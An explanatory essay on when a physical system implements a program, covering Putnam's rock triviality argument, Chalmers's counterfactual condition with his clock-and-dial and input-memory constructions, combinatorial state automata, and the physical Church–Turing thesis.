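# When does a physical system run a program? Triviality arguments, observer-relativity, chaos and chance

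## What it means for an object to run a program

Computer scientists define programs, and the machines that run them, mathematically, as lists of states and symbols with rules that lead from one to the next. Laptops are made of silicon, copper and plastic, yet people say that they run programs. Philosophers call this relation between a physical object and an abstract program *implementation*, and they disagree about what it consists in. Shagrir (2022) observes in *The Nature of Physical Computation* that people readily describe laptops, smartphones and even nervous systems as computing, but seldom stomachs, hurricanes or rocks. It is hard to say what a laptop has that a rock lacks. Some philosophers have concluded that there is no such difference, because someone can always match the states of a rock to the states of any program.

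The question of when a physical system runs a program matters most to the theory of mind, where one influential view holds that having a mind is running the right program. Physicists and logicians ask a related question, whether a computer could in principle calculate everything that happens in nature. The two questions share a vocabulary, and writers often confuse them. Both depend on a few concepts that logicians developed from the 1930s onward.

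### Automata, Turing machines and traces

A *finite-state automaton* is an abstract machine with a finite list of states and a rule that gives the next state, and sometimes an output, for each state and input. For example, one such machine reads 0s and 1s one at a time and outputs whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. It needs two states, E for even and O for odd, and it starts in E. The example is adapted from *What is functionalism?* (1996), an encyclopedia article by the philosopher Ned Block.

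| Current state | Input 0 | Input 1 |
|---|---|---|
| E | stay in E, output "even" | go to O, output "odd" |
| O | stay in O, output "odd" | go to E, output "even" |

These four entries define the machine completely. They don't specify what E and O are made of, and Block points out that gears and pulleys would work as well as electronics. Being in state E just means that a 1 will lead to O and the output "odd", a 0 will change nothing, and so on through the table. Some automata take no input. A machine that flips between two states, 0 and 1, has a table with only two entries, and once started it can only run 0101 and so on forever.

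An automaton of this kind can store only as much information as its list of states allows. It cannot check whether an arbitrarily long string has as many 0s as 1s, because the difference between the two counts can grow too large for any finite list of states to track. The *Turing machine*, which Alan Turing described in 1936, removes that limit by adding an unlimited tape divided into squares. At each step the machine reads the symbol in one square, and its finite table gives the symbol to write there, the direction to move and the next state. Other logicians of the time defined calculation by rule in quite different ways, but all the definitions, including Turing's, turned out to pick out the same functions. Turing also showed that there are universal machines, which can imitate any other Turing machine whose table is written on their tape.

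Even so, Turing machines cannot compute most functions. Each machine is defined by a finite table, and all possible finite tables can be put in a single numbered list. But there are too many functions that assign a 0 or a 1 to every whole number to put them all in such a list. The best-known function that no Turing machine can compute is the halting function, which specifies, for every Turing machine and every input, whether the machine will ever stop.

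When the odd-or-even machine receives the inputs 1, 0, 1, it passes through the states E, O, O, E. This sequence is its *trace* on that run. The run uses three of the four entries in the machine's table, leaving out the one for a 0 received in state E. A faulty twin that differs only in that entry, going to O instead of staying in E, would have the same trace. The two machines differ only in what they would have done with other inputs, so a trace by itself doesn't settle which table a machine has. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a survey of objections to conscious computers, gives an arithmetical example. An object whose states match 3 × 3 = 9 on one occasion has not yet multiplied, because a multiplier would also have given the right product for other numbers.

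### The simple mapping account

What must be true of an object for it to run one of these machines? The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave an early answer in the 1960s, which Peter Godfrey-Smith later named the *simple mapping account*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* sets it out in two clauses, which come to this:

A physical system implements a program if there is a map f from the system's physical states to the program's states such that, whenever the program goes from f(p) to s, the system goes from p to a physical state q with f(q) = s.

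Translating the object's physical state with f and then applying the program's rule must give the same program state as letting the object take its step and then translating the result with f.

Physics describes objects with quantities that vary continuously, so physical states usually far outnumber program states, and f has to map many physical states to one program state. Wolpert and Korbel's *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) builds this into its definition by assigning each program state a set of physical states, with no overlap between the sets. Under the laws that govern the object, every state in one set must then evolve into a state in the set for the program's next state.

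An ordinary logic gate illustrates the account. It is a circuit with two input wires and one output wire, and someone with a voltmeter might record these voltages.

| First input | Second input | Output | Read through f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V | 0 V | 0 V | 0, 0 → 0 |
| 0 V | +5 V | 0 V | 0, 1 → 0 |
| +5 V | 0 V | 0 V | 1, 0 → 0 |
| +5 V | +5 V | +5 V | 1, 1 → 1 |

The first three columns are plain physics. The last column comes from a map with f(+5 V) = 1 and f(0 V) = 0, which *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) uses for its example of a gate. Under f, the output is 1 exactly when both inputs are 1, which is the logical function AND. To check the definition, take the program's step from the inputs 1, 0 to the output 0. A gate with five volts on its first wire and none on its second goes to zero volts, and f(0 V) = 0. The other rows pass in the same way, so the gate implements AND under f.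 Real voltages vary a little, so in practice f sends a band around five volts to 1 and a band around zero to 0, and the designer has to keep the circuit out of the gap between them. With a handful of such gates, a few NOT gates (which turn 1 into 0 and 0 into 1) and a circuit that holds a voltage from one step to the next, an engineer can build the odd-or-even machine.

The engineer chose the map f before building anything. Nobody did that for a brain or an ant colony, so the scientist has to infer a map or impose one, as Wolpert and Korbel stress. They also prove that a system that can act as a universal Turing machine implements infinitely many programs under different maps, even though its laws stay the same. The system's starting state encodes a program and some data. If we consider only the starting states that encode one particular program, and count only the data as input, then under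 this new map the system runs that program and nothing else. The same step works for every program.

That proof concerns systems that are already very capable, but the simple mapping account also counts much simpler systems as running programs. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a rock that lies in the morning sun and warms from temperature T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. Suppose we map T and T+2 to 0, and T+1 and T+3 to 1. Each time the rock was in a state mapped to 0, it went on to a state mapped to 1, and vice versa, so during that time it implemented the two-state machine that runs 0101. We chose the map after the fact, and it leaves out what a rock at temperature T would do in the evening, when it would cool, but the account as stated doesn't require the map to cover this. Putnam argued in 1988 that the same can be done for any automaton without inputs and practically any object. His is a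 *triviality argument*, which concludes that, on a given account of implementation, nearly every system implements nearly every program.

### What depends on it

Schweizer (2019), in *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered*, remarks that nobody thinks the simple mapping account endangers electrical engineering. It is a bigger threat in the philosophy of mind, because of a view called functionalism. Functionalists hold that a state is a pain because of its place in a network of causes and effects. Injury causes it, and it causes anxiety and cries of "ouch". Block compares this with the automaton, where there is nothing more to say about state E than how it relates to inputs, outputs and the other state. *Computational functionalism* adds that the network is that of a program, so having a mind, or being conscious, consists in implementing the right kind of computation. Much of the view's appeal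 is that it allows a human, a Martian and a robot to all be in pain, whatever each has inside.

On this view, which programs are implemented determines which minds exist, so a loose definition of implementation can imply minds where nobody believes there are any. Schweizer illustrates this with a bucket of water. Suppose scientists discover the program that the human brain runs and that makes it a mind. By the simple mapping account, there is a map from the jostling molecules in the bucket to the states of that program, so the bucket runs it too. Since anything that runs the program has a mind, the bucket has one.

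One of the steps must be rejected, and philosophers disagree over which. Putnam gave up computational functionalism. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) defends the claim that the right computation suffices for a mind, which he thinks the ambitions of artificial intelligence rest on. He argues that genuine implementation requires far more than Putnam's maps supply. Schweizer keeps the liberal maps and gives up the sufficiency claim, which had made computation look like the essence of mentality. He argues that the brain may well run a program that is essential to its being a mind, even if not everything that runs the program is a mind. A system must also deal with the world in the many ways that minds do, and the bucket does none of this. His reply still allows for a computational science of the mind. John Searle has raised the further worry that if a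 program belongs to an object only under someone's interpretation, then functionalism implies that the object is in pain only under someone's interpretation too.

### Running a program and being calculable

A stone dropped from rest falls ½gt² in time t, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Ignoring air resistance, a Turing machine can calculate how far the stone has fallen at any moment, to any desired precision. This relates the stone to numbers that a machine prints elsewhere, but it doesn't show that the stone runs a program for falling. Such a program squares the time, multiplies by g and halves the result, and no part of the stone holds the time or does any multiplying. *Autonomous Physical Computation* (2026) takes the same view of a rock's trajectory. The rock's state carries the effects of the forces on it, but the rock has no parts organised so that their states reliably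 stand for a program's states and change as the program requires. A defender of the simple mapping account might construct a map under which the stone does run the program, but the stone would then run it because of that map, not because a Turing machine can calculate its fall.

Conversely, an object can run a program even if some of its behavior can't be calculated. A laptop implements a spreadsheet program through its voltages, sorted into bands. If an atom in its case decays at a moment that no calculation could have predicted, the program keeps running.

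A third claim, often made alongside these two, is that the universe is itself a computer. Konrad Zuse and Edward Fredkin proposed that it is a giant cellular automaton, a grid of cells in which each cell has finitely many states and updates them according to the states of its neighbours. For this to be literally true, space, time and every physical quantity would have to come in discrete steps at some scale too small to observe, or emerge from something that does. Most mainstream physics assumes the contrary, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds little positive evidence for the proposal. Seth Lloyd's version, in which the universe is a quantum computer, would require less revision of physics. If Zuse and Fredkin were right, a Turing machine could simulate the world step by step. But a world that a Turing machine could simulate need not be a cellular automaton, since a world of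 continuous quantities might be calculable too. Even if the universe computes its own next state, that gives no reason to think that a stone in it runs a chess program.

### The physical Church–Turing thesis

The claim that nature is calculable is usually called the *physical Church–Turing thesis*. It says that a Turing machine can calculate whatever physical processes do. The name comes from the original Church–Turing thesis, after Turing and Alonzo Church, which says instead that a Turing machine can calculate whatever a person could calculate by following a finite list of clear instructions. Piccinini (2011), in *The Physical Church–Turing Thesis*, divided the many formulations of the physical thesis into bold and modest ones.

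Copeland and Shagrir state a bold thesis and a modest one in *Physical Computability Theses*. The bold thesis is that a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system, including stones, storms and stars, to any desired accuracy. The modest thesis is that a Turing machine can compute every function that a physical *computing* system computes. How much the modest thesis covers depends on what counts as computing. Piccinini requires inputs and outputs that a user can read, a rule linking them that can be stated without mentioning the physical process, and a device that the user can set to a chosen input and run again. A radioactive sample clicking at random meets hardly any of these conditions, so its clicks may count against the bold thesis but not against Piccinini's version of the modest one.

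The bold thesis needs its phrase about accuracy because, by the same counting argument as before, most real numbers have digits that no Turing machine can print. If position is continuous, a rolling ball's position is nearly always such a number, so a thesis that demanded exact values would fail as soon as anything moved. Approximation avoids this problem. For example, a Turing machine can calculate the sum of two lengths to within a thousandth of a metre if it is given each length to within half a thousandth, even if it could never have produced the digits of either length by itself. A physical quantity is therefore *Turing-computable* when a Turing machine can calculate it to any requested precision from sufficiently precise initial data, even if the calculation takes longer than the age of the universe.

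The bold thesis implies the modest one, since computing systems are physical systems. Copeland and Shagrir add a "super-bold" thesis, which extends to questions about the whole unbounded future, such as whether the solar system is stable. A machine might be able to give the planets' positions on any particular date and still be unable to determine whether the system is stable. Copeland and Shagrir regard all three theses as open empirical hypotheses. Each physical theory has its own version of the thesis, as *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity* (2026) points out, and the versions can differ in truth value. An equation with an uncomputable solution refutes the thesis for the theory that contains the equation. Whether it also refutes the thesis for the actual world depends on how well the theory describes the world.

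## Putnam's rock: matching any object to any automaton

In the 1970s the philosopher Ian Hinckfuss described a pail of spring water standing in the sun, full of convection currents, breeding bacteria and vast numbers of colliding molecules. He suggested that with so much going on, the water might by chance briefly go through the steps of a human being's program, and a functionalist would have to grant that the pail then had thoughts and feelings. Schweizer's bucket is a later version of this example. Hinckfuss offered no method for finding the program in the water, so a functionalist could answer that such a coincidence is possible but far too unlikely to worry about.

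According to *From Maps to Metabolism*, Putnam did more than any other philosopher to establish computational functionalism in the 1960s and 1970s. Shagrir quotes his 1967 remark that everything is a probabilistic automaton "under some description". Putnam publicly gave up the view in *Representation and Reality* (1988). The book's appendix contains his proof, which doesn't depend on luck, that every ordinary open system implements every automaton without inputs. An open system is one that its surroundings can act on, such as a rock in a field.

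### The proof

Putnam begins with an object's total state, which is a complete description of its physical makeup. He claims that an ordinary open system is never in the same total state twice. A rock is exposed to light and gravity from the bodies around it, and some of these, such as the Sun as it crosses the sky, change steadily enough to serve as natural clocks. Their influence leaves the rock in a slightly different state at every moment.

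Next he picks a period, from 12:00 to 12:07, and cuts it into seven one-minute intervals. Let s1 be the set of total states the rock passes through from 12:00 until just before 12:01, s2 the set from 12:01 until just before 12:02, and so on up to s7. Because the rock never repeats a total state, no two of these sets overlap.

The two-state flipping automaton, with its states called A and B, runs ABABABA over seven steps. Putnam defines a physical state a, which the rock is in whenever its total state belongs to s1, s3, s5 or s7, and a physical state b, which covers s2, s4 and s6. He maps a to A and b to B. At 12:00 the rock is in s1 and therefore in a, which maps to A. A minute later it is in s2 and therefore in b, which maps to B. By 12:07 the rock has gone through ABABABA, which is all the simple mapping account requires.

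The argument also works for automata other than the flipping one. A traffic light that goes from red to green to amber and back to red is an automaton with three states, and the same rock runs that automaton during the same seven minutes.

| Interval | Rock | Flipping automaton | Traffic light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00–12:01 | s1 | A | red |
| 12:01–12:02 | s2 | B | green |
| 12:02–12:03 | s3 | A | amber |
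| 12:03–12:04 | s4 | B | red |
| 12:04–12:05 | s5 | A | green |
| 12:05–12:06 | s6 | B | amber |
| 12:06–12:07 | s7 | A | red |

For the traffic light, "red" covers s1, s4 and s7, "green" covers s2 and s5, and "amber" covers s3 and s6. The same recipe works for any automaton without inputs. We write down its trace, divide the period into as many intervals as the trace has steps, and group together the intervals matched to the same state. Even if the trace has seven million steps, we can divide seven minutes into that many intervals. We only need to know that the rock keeps changing.

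Some readers complain that Putnam's physical states vary with time, as if a meant one thing at 12:00 and another at 12:02. Chalmers answers that they misread the proof, which uses clock times only to pick out a fixed collection of total states. If the rock could somehow return next week to one of the total states in s1, it would be in a again.

Putnam's argument depends more on the claim that total states never recur. If the same total state occurred in both the second minute and the third, it would count as both B and A, and the mapping would fail. Chrisley (1995), in *Why Everything Doesn't Realize Every Computation*, thinks Putnam gives no good reason to rule this out. In his view, Putnam could guarantee that states never recur only by treating the time a state occurs as part of the state, and states that differ only in their date don't help show which states cause which. Chalmers also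 has doubts, since signals from several sources might cancel out and let the rock repeat a state. He doesn't contest the claim, because even if some objects do repeat, a proof that every non-repeating object implements every automaton would be alarming enough.

Shagrir explains what Putnam's theorem would mean for computer science. Programmers work hard to find faster ways of splitting a large number into its prime factors. If the theorem holds, this work is pointless, because a rock already runs the slow methods and the fast ones at the same time. The theorem would also be a problem for the theory of mind. Rocks would have minds, and because a brain is also an open system, Shagrir argues in *Computation, implementation, cognition* that each person's brain would implement every program sufficient for a mind, so each person should have all possible minds at once.

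### What the rock would have done otherwise

Because the matching states might be a coincidence, Putnam also argued that the rock's being in a *causes* it to go into b. He used a second physical principle, that electromagnetic and gravitational fields are continuous except at isolated points. The fields inside the rock must therefore join smoothly with those at its surface. He inferred that the inside of the rock at one moment would not fit the surface conditions of any other moment. A being with unlimited mathematical ability who knew that the rock was in a at some time, and knew the conditions at its surface at that time, could therefore work out the rock's total state. Given the laws of nature and the surface conditions for the following minutes, the being could then calculate everything the rock goes on to do, including its arrival in b.

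Chalmers objects to Putnam's use of the surface conditions for the following minutes, because they include everything that the surroundings will do to the rock, and anyone could derive the next state from that information. The proof needs the rock's present state, perhaps together with its present surroundings, to lead to b, and Putnam's construction doesn't provide this. If a cloud had covered the Sun at 12:01, or a hiker had kicked the rock, the rock would have gone into total states that it never actually reached, and these belong to none of the seven sets. The map covers only what actually happened in those seven minutes, whereas a working laptop would still run its spreadsheet if a cloud passed.

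Chrisley also questions this step, by asking what Putnam means by "cause". In the book, Putnam defends a notion from mathematical physics and illustrates it with a man called Smith, who drops a stone on a glass. Suppose that only two courses of events are possible under the given conditions. In one, Smith drops the stone and his face twitches at the same moment, and in the other he does neither. Someone who knows this can predict from the twitch alone that the glass will break, and in the physicist's equations the twitch is related to the breaking just as the drop is. Putnam accepts this and counts both connections as causal. Chrisley thinks this makes causation far too easy to find. He gives the example of a computer animation of a Turing machine, whose pictures match the machine's states one by one. We say only that the screen depicts a Turing machine, partly because no picture causes the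 next.

He also asks what a computational description is for. If we know which program a laptop runs, we can predict what it will do next. We can also say in advance that the rock will be in B between 12:07 and 12:08, but only because we can wait to see which total states it passes through in that minute and then add them to the group for B. That prediction can't fail, so we learn nothing about the rock from it.

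Chalmers also objects that Putnam's map leaves out any states that the automaton doesn't enter during the run. Suppose the traffic light has a fourth state, flashing. The light starts in this state after a power cut, then goes to red and never returns to flashing. The rock's run began at red, so it matched the sequence red, green, amber, red and so on, and Putnam's map has no physical states for flashing. We could assign some total states that the rock never occupied, but we would have no reason to believe that a rock placed in one of them would go into a state that maps to red. Putnam has matched only the automaton's trace, an observation that Chalmers credits to Joseph O'Rourke.

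Chalmers therefore strengthens the definition with what philosophers now call the *counterfactual condition*. The system must also be such that it would have made the program's other transitions, had it been in other states or received other inputs. For an automaton without inputs, this comes to the following:

For every transition from P to Q in the automaton's table, if the system is in any physical state that the map sends to P, however it got there, this causes it to enter a state that the map sends to Q.

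The words "however it came to be there" matter because Chalmers wants a statement about what would happen if the rock were in such a state, whether or not it ever is. In ordinary logic, "if the rock is in such a state, it goes to red" is true if the rock is never in such a state, so the rock would automatically satisfy every unused line of the table.

Putnam had anticipated a similar complaint. Some philosophers analyse causation by asking whether the effect would have occurred without the cause, and they answer by looking at the possible situation most similar to the actual one. Putnam objected that "most similar" is vaguer than the notion it is supposed to explain. Chalmers replies that his condition involves no such comparison. It covers all, or nearly all, situations in which the system is in the given state, whether or not they resemble the actual one. He compares it to the law of gravity,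 which holds wherever there are two masses. If bodies attracted each other only between 12:00 and 12:07 today, because of some oddity in their surroundings, nobody would call it a law.

*From Maps to Metabolism* (November 2026) still argues from the premise that any physical system, under a suitable map, implements any given computation over a finite stretch of time. It concludes that if consciousness requires only computational structure, then rocks, clouds, rivers and the economy can be conscious. Anyone who accepts Chalmers's condition will reject the premise, because Chalmers says that matching a finite stretch is not enough. Critics of the condition include Bishop, who replied to Chalmers in *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002).

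### A clock and a dial

After blocking Putnam's proof, Chalmers shows that it is easy to repair. The repair requires an object with two ordinary parts, a *clock* and a *dial*. A clock here is any part that reliably goes through a sequence of different states, whatever happens around it. A dial is a part that can be set to any of a number of positions and then stays there. Chalmers proves that every physical system with both parts implements every automaton without inputs, this time satisfying the counterfactual condition.

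We can write the state of a rock with a wristwatch and a dial strapped to it as [clock, dial]. The clock advances and the dial doesn't move, so if the rock starts in [1,1], it goes on to [2,1], [3,1], [4,1] and so on. We can now match the rock to the traffic light with four states. If the dial is at 1 on the actual run and the light starts at red, we map [1,1] to red, [2,1] to green, [3,1] to amber, [4,1] to red again, and so on. This run doesn't include flashing, so we use the states the rock would have gone through with the dial at 2, and map [1,2] to flashing. Flashing leads to red, so [2,2] must map to red, [3,2] to green, and so on.

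| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 | Clock at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | red | green | amber | red | green |
| Dial at 2 | flashing | red | green | amber | red |

The whole automaton is now in the table. The states that count as red are [1,1], [4,1], [2,2], [5,2] and others further along. Each of them goes to the state on its right, which is green. The only state that counts as flashing is [1,2], which goes to [2,2], a red state. If another state had still been missing, we would have used a third position of the dial, then a fourth if necessary. An automaton with a thousand states can't need more than a thousand positions.

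Neither of the earlier objections applies any longer. A passing cloud doesn't upset the run, because the clock keeps going whatever the weather does. The unused transition now corresponds to something real, since the rock would have gone from flashing to red if somebody had set the dial to 2 before the start. A small difficulty is that if the clock stops at 5, the states in the last column have no successors, although the automaton's table gives them some. Chalmers avoids this by supposing a clock with an infinite sequence of states, which he thinks most continuous systems probably contain.

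A rock may not even need the wristwatch. Different marks on a stone can serve as the positions of a dial, and Chalmers suggests that patterns of radioactive decay might contain reliable sequences. He concludes that Putnam's result survives in only slightly weakened form. An opponent of computational functionalism could take this as a victory, because the counterfactual condition was supposed to separate real implementations from matched traces, and for automata without inputs, adding something as simple as a wristwatch is enough to meet it.

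### Unnatural states

Many readers will feel that the trick lies instead in how the states are grouped. Physically, [1,1], [4,1], [2,2] and [5,2] have nothing in common, and we put them together only because we wanted all of them to be red. Putnam's a likewise lumps together whatever the rock happened to be like in four separate minutes. These readers will want to say that groupings like a are not genuine states of the rock, and that a proper theory should admit only natural states.

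Chalmers mentions this reply but declines to use it. He doesn't think there is an objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that could support the reply, and it would have to be objective because whether something has a mind is supposed to be an objective matter. A laptop, for example, may store a 1 both as a charge on a chip and as a magnetised patch on a disk, which are physically very different. A rule against grouping such different states together would rule out the laptop along with the rock. A rule that allowed only the groups people find useful would let the laptop in, but then whether a thing has a mind would depend partly on what people find useful.

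Other philosophers think that some restriction on grouping is unavoidable. Matthias Scheutz insists on this most strongly. Shagrir reports his view that, without a restriction, Putnam's theorem might apply even to the stricter accounts of implementation. Jack Copeland proposes that nobody may assign the labels after the run is over. This rules out the rock at noon, but it is less clear that it rules out the clock and dial, since we can write out their table before the clock starts. Others have proposed a formal measure of how simple a map is. This gives "unnatural" a definite meaning, but one would still have to say how complicated a map may become before the object no longer runs the program.

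One attempt to define naturalness comes from research on unconventional computation, in which people try to compute with materials that nobody designed as computers. Putnam's theorem is a practical problem for them, because if every material implements everything, none is more promising than another. *A Perspective on Putnam's Realizability Theorem in the Context of Unconventional Computation* (2015) looks for an algorithm that would identify the automaton a given physical system naturally implements, with an emphasis on what someone can actually use the system for. That is a sensible standard for choosing a material, but Chalmers can't adopt that kind of standard for minds. *Computation in Context* (2024) judges that no reply to Putnam has clearly won, and proposes that a system implements a computation only relative to a way of regarding it that the context makes salient. Once such a way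 is fixed, there is little reason to think that computation is trivial. Defenders of computational functionalism would be reluctant to accept this proposal, because it would be odd if whether someone is in pain depended on the context in which others regard them.

### Why automata without inputs are too simple

Chalmers attributes this result to the simplicity of the automata. In an automaton without inputs, every state has exactly one successor. Since the number of states is finite, any run eventually returns to a state it has already visited and then repeats the same loop forever. The four-state traffic light is a loop of three states with one extra state leading into it. Larger automata of this kind may have several loops, longer paths into them, and paths that merge, but no other structure. A clock provides an unbranching sequence of states, and a dial provides as many separate sequences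 as needed, so a clock and a dial can match any of these automata. Chalmers notes that theorists of computation hardly ever use such automata because they are so trivial.

On this diagnosis the theorem is harmless. Rocks with clocks and dials do implement every automaton without inputs, but no such automaton was a plausible description of a mind. If someone had called out or the light had changed, a person would have done something else, and a description that leaves this out misses most of what we mean by thinking. Chalmers remarks that a wind-up toy, or perhaps a videotape of his life, could go through the same sequence of states without thinking. He concedes that this can be questioned. Tim Maudlin had argued in 1989 that it is hard to see how possibilities that never come about could affect what someone is experiencing now.

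People who are blind, deaf and completely paralysed seem to have no inputs or outputs, yet they can have minds, so perhaps a mind can be an automaton without inputs after all. Chalmers answers that such people can still respond to inputs if we draw the boundary of the system inside the sense organs. If something stimulated the optic nerve or the visual cortex, their internal state would change in complicated ways. A rock with a clock and a dial lacks this capacity because its next state is the same whatever reaches it from outside.

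Functionalists therefore need an automaton whose next state can depend on its input. Putnam saw that his theorem doesn't apply directly to such automata. If the inputs and outputs must be of a particular physical kind, such as signals from sense organs and movements of limbs, a rock can't implement the automaton because it can't receive those inputs or produce those outputs.

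## The machine that prints only zeros: adding inputs, outputs and parts

Putnam accepted that a rock lacks the inputs and outputs of a word processor or a person. He argued that any system with the right inputs and outputs implements every automaton that shares them, whatever goes on inside. Chalmers illustrates this claim with two machines. The *zero-printer* prints 0 whatever number it receives. The *prime-tester* does an exhaustive calculation to check whether the number is prime, but prints 0 at every step and again at the end, whatever the result. The two machines give the same output for every input, but only the prime-tester does any arithmetic.

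### Same behaviour, different insides

Putnam argues that the zero-printer implements the prime-tester in the same way he argued about the rock. As numbers come in, the zero-printer passes through physical states that never recur. We write down the states the prime-tester would go through if it received the same numbers, and pair them in order with the zero-printer's states. The outputs already agree, because both machines print only zeros.

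Putnam concluded that functionalism, if correct, would imply behaviourism, the view that having a mental state is just being disposed to behave in certain ways. Suppose two people wince and say "ouch", one in pain and the other pretending. A behaviourist can distinguish them only by what they would do, whereas a functionalist can also point to a difference inside them. But if anything that behaves like a given automaton implements it, the functionalist has no internal difference to point to. The result would also damage the scientific study of the mind. Sprevak (2012) points out in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation* that researchers often disagree about which method the brain uses to get from input to output, and that on Putnam's view it would use every method at once.

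Putnam's matching again covers only what happened on one run. For automata with inputs and outputs, the counterfactual condition requires more:

For every entry (S, I) → (S′, O) in the automaton's table, if the system is in any state that the map sends to S and receives any input that the map sends to I, this causes it to enter a state that the map sends to S′ and produce an output that the map sends to O.

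If the zero-printer received a 7, Putnam's map doesn't guarantee anything about what would have happened if the machine had received an 8. A clock and a dial were enough for automata without inputs, but they don't help here, because the prime-tester has to go into different states for 7 and 8.

### A paper tape and a dial

The prime-tester's table is too long to write out, but a small machine raises the same problem. The odd-or-even machine has two states, E and O. If we replace all its outputs with 0, we get a *silent counter*, which still keeps track of the 1s. To use the dial, we can add a state F that the machine never enters if it starts in E. From F, either input leads to O.

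Chalmers shows that the zero-printer can implement machines like this if it has a dial and an *input memory*, a part that goes into a different state for every possible sequence of inputs. The input memory could be a paper tape on which the machine punches each input. We can then match every combination of tape and dial states to a state of the silent counter.

| Tape so far | Dial at 1 | Dial at 2 |
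|---|---|---|
| blank | E | F |
| 0 | E | O |
| 1 | O | O |
| 0, 0 | E | O |
| 0, 1 | O | E |
| 1, 0 | O | O |
| 1, 1 | E | E |

The table continues for as long as there is tape. With the dial at 1, we start in E and follow the silent counter's rules for the inputs on the tape. With the dial at 2, we start in F and do the same. For example, if the dial is at 1 and the tape reads 1, 1, the device counts as being in E. If it then receives a 1, the tape will read 1, 1, 1, which counts as O. If it receives a 0 instead, the tape will read 1, 1, 0, which counts as E. Both changes follow the silent counter's rules, and so does every other entry in the table. Because different input histories always leave different tapes, no physical state ever has to count as two states of the silent counter.

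The same method turns the zero-printer into the prime-tester. We match each tape to the stage of the calculation that the prime-tester would have reached after the inputs on that tape. Any system with an input memory and a dial implements every automaton that has the same dependence of outputs on inputs. This result is much weaker than Putnam's original theorem, since a rock doesn't have the right outputs. But Chalmers finds it counterintuitive, and it helps functionalism little. If finite-state automata are what matters for minds, two people who would behave alike in every situation must have the same mental life, provided each carries a video camera to record inputs and a dial in a pocket.

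The result may also extend to a *giant lookup table*, an imaginary device that Block described in 1981. It stores a response to every possible series of inputs and has essentially no thoughts. A real table would be finite, so on a strict reading it could fail the counterfactual condition once its entries run out. Chalmers asks whether humans, whose lifetimes are also finite, meet the condition any better.

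He gives another route to behaviourism that doesn't need a tape or a dial. We can map all the states of the prime-tester to the single state of the zero-printer, so the prime-tester also implements the zero-printer. By a standard theorem, any two finite-state automata whose outputs depend on their inputs in the same way implement a common simpler automaton by this kind of mapping. Suppose that when a system implements both a simple automaton and a more elaborate version of it, and either would account for its behaviour, its mental properties come from the simple one. This principle is plausible because the extra structure looks like mere detail, but it implies that any two systems that behave alike have the same mental properties. A functionalist who wants to avoid behaviourism must reject the principle or stop describing minds as finite-state automata.

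Nevertheless, the counterfactual condition excludes a great deal. Consider a device with ten states and two possible inputs, and ignore its outputs. Its table has twenty entries, each of which could name any of ten states, so there are 10²⁰ possible tables. We can match the device's states to the states in a table in 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 ways, and each way fixes all twenty entries. The device therefore implements fewer than one in 27 trillion of the possible tables. The fraction is smaller for larger systems. This won't satisfy someone who thinks a system should implement only one computation, because grouping the ten states also yields smaller automata. The count also assumes that the device has a fixed list of states, while a tape supplies a new state with every input.

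### Automata with parts

Chalmers doubts that we can solve the problem by requiring every state of an automaton to correspond to something that makes a difference to the output, though he considers a rule like this. The rule is meant to exclude the zero-printer, whose tape has no effect on what it prints. But it might also exclude the real prime-tester, which we wanted to count, because that machine's calculations make no difference to its output either.

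He changes the automaton instead. The states of a finite-state automaton have no internal structure, but the states of computers and brains consist of many parts that affect each other. A *combinatorial state automaton* has a state made up of separate components, written [S¹, S², …, Sⁿ], each of which can take a finite number of values. Its rules give each component's next value in terms of the current values of all the components and the inputs. The components might stand for squares on a Turing machine's tape or cells in a cellular automaton.

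A physical system implements a combinatorial state automaton if we can divide it into separate regions, one for each component, and map the physical states of each region to the values of its component, so that the counterfactual condition holds for every entry in the table. Whenever the regions are in states that map to an entry's combination of values and the system receives that entry's input, this must cause the regions to go into states that map to the right new combination and the system to produce the right output.

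The effect is easiest to see in a machine with three cells in a ring, A, B and C, each holding 0 or 1. At every step, B takes the value A held, C takes the value B held, and A takes the value C held. A ring that starts at 1, 0, 0 goes to 0, 1, 0, then 0, 0, 1, then back to 1, 0, 0. The cells can hold eight combinations of values, so we could also describe the ring as a finite-state automaton with eight states and no inputs. A rock with a clock and a four-position dial implements this automaton.

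Dividing the rock into three regions, each with its own clock, isn't enough to implement the three-cell version. Suppose the clock in region A goes from position 1 to position 2. Position 2 must now count as 1 if C held 1, and as 0 if C held 0. But A's clock goes to position 2 either way, so no map will work. Giving each region a record of the outside inputs doesn't help, because region A still has no record of what was in C. To implement the ring, region A must respond to region C, as it would if an engineer had wired them together.

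Components also give Chalmers a second answer about people who are blind, deaf and completely paralysed, one that doesn't need inputs. If one neuron in such a person's brain had been in a different state, other neurons would then have behaved differently, and an automaton with components can describe this.

### The cost of cheating

We can still cheat if every region keeps a record of all the regions. Suppose that A holds a string of symbols *a*, B holds *b* and C holds *c*, and that at the next step each region's string becomes *abc*. Any region's string now gives the whole previous state of the system, so we can decide what that string should count as in A, in B and in C without our choices ever conflicting. If someone had put a different string in C, all three regions would have ended up with different strings, and we could have matched those correctly too.

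However, each string now triples in length at every step. After ten steps it is 59,049 times its original length, and after 100 steps it is 3¹⁰⁰ times, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. After 105 steps, a region that started as a single atom would need about as many atoms as the Earth contains, and after 168 steps, more than the observable universe contains. In an automaton with *n* components, the strings grow by a factor of *n* at every step, since each region must record what all *n* regions held. With a billion components, a region would need more atoms than the universe has after only nine steps. Chalmers says an automaton as complex as a brain would reach this point within a fraction of a second of the brain's life.

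He argues that anyone who matches states while ignoring how the parts affect one another will run into this explosion. An ordinary computer avoids it because it can discard information about its past. A cell that holds 1 needn't record how it came to hold 1, because its physical state already has the right effects on its neighbours.

Chalmers admits that the giant cheating system still counts as an implementation by his definition, even though nobody could build it. One could accept this and say that a system so large contains every computation, just as the library in Borges's story "The Library of Babel" contains every possible book. It might not follow that the system contains every mind. If the right computation produces a mind only because of the laws of nature in our universe, a merely imaginable system need not have any minds. If it does so as a matter of logic, the system would have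 minds.

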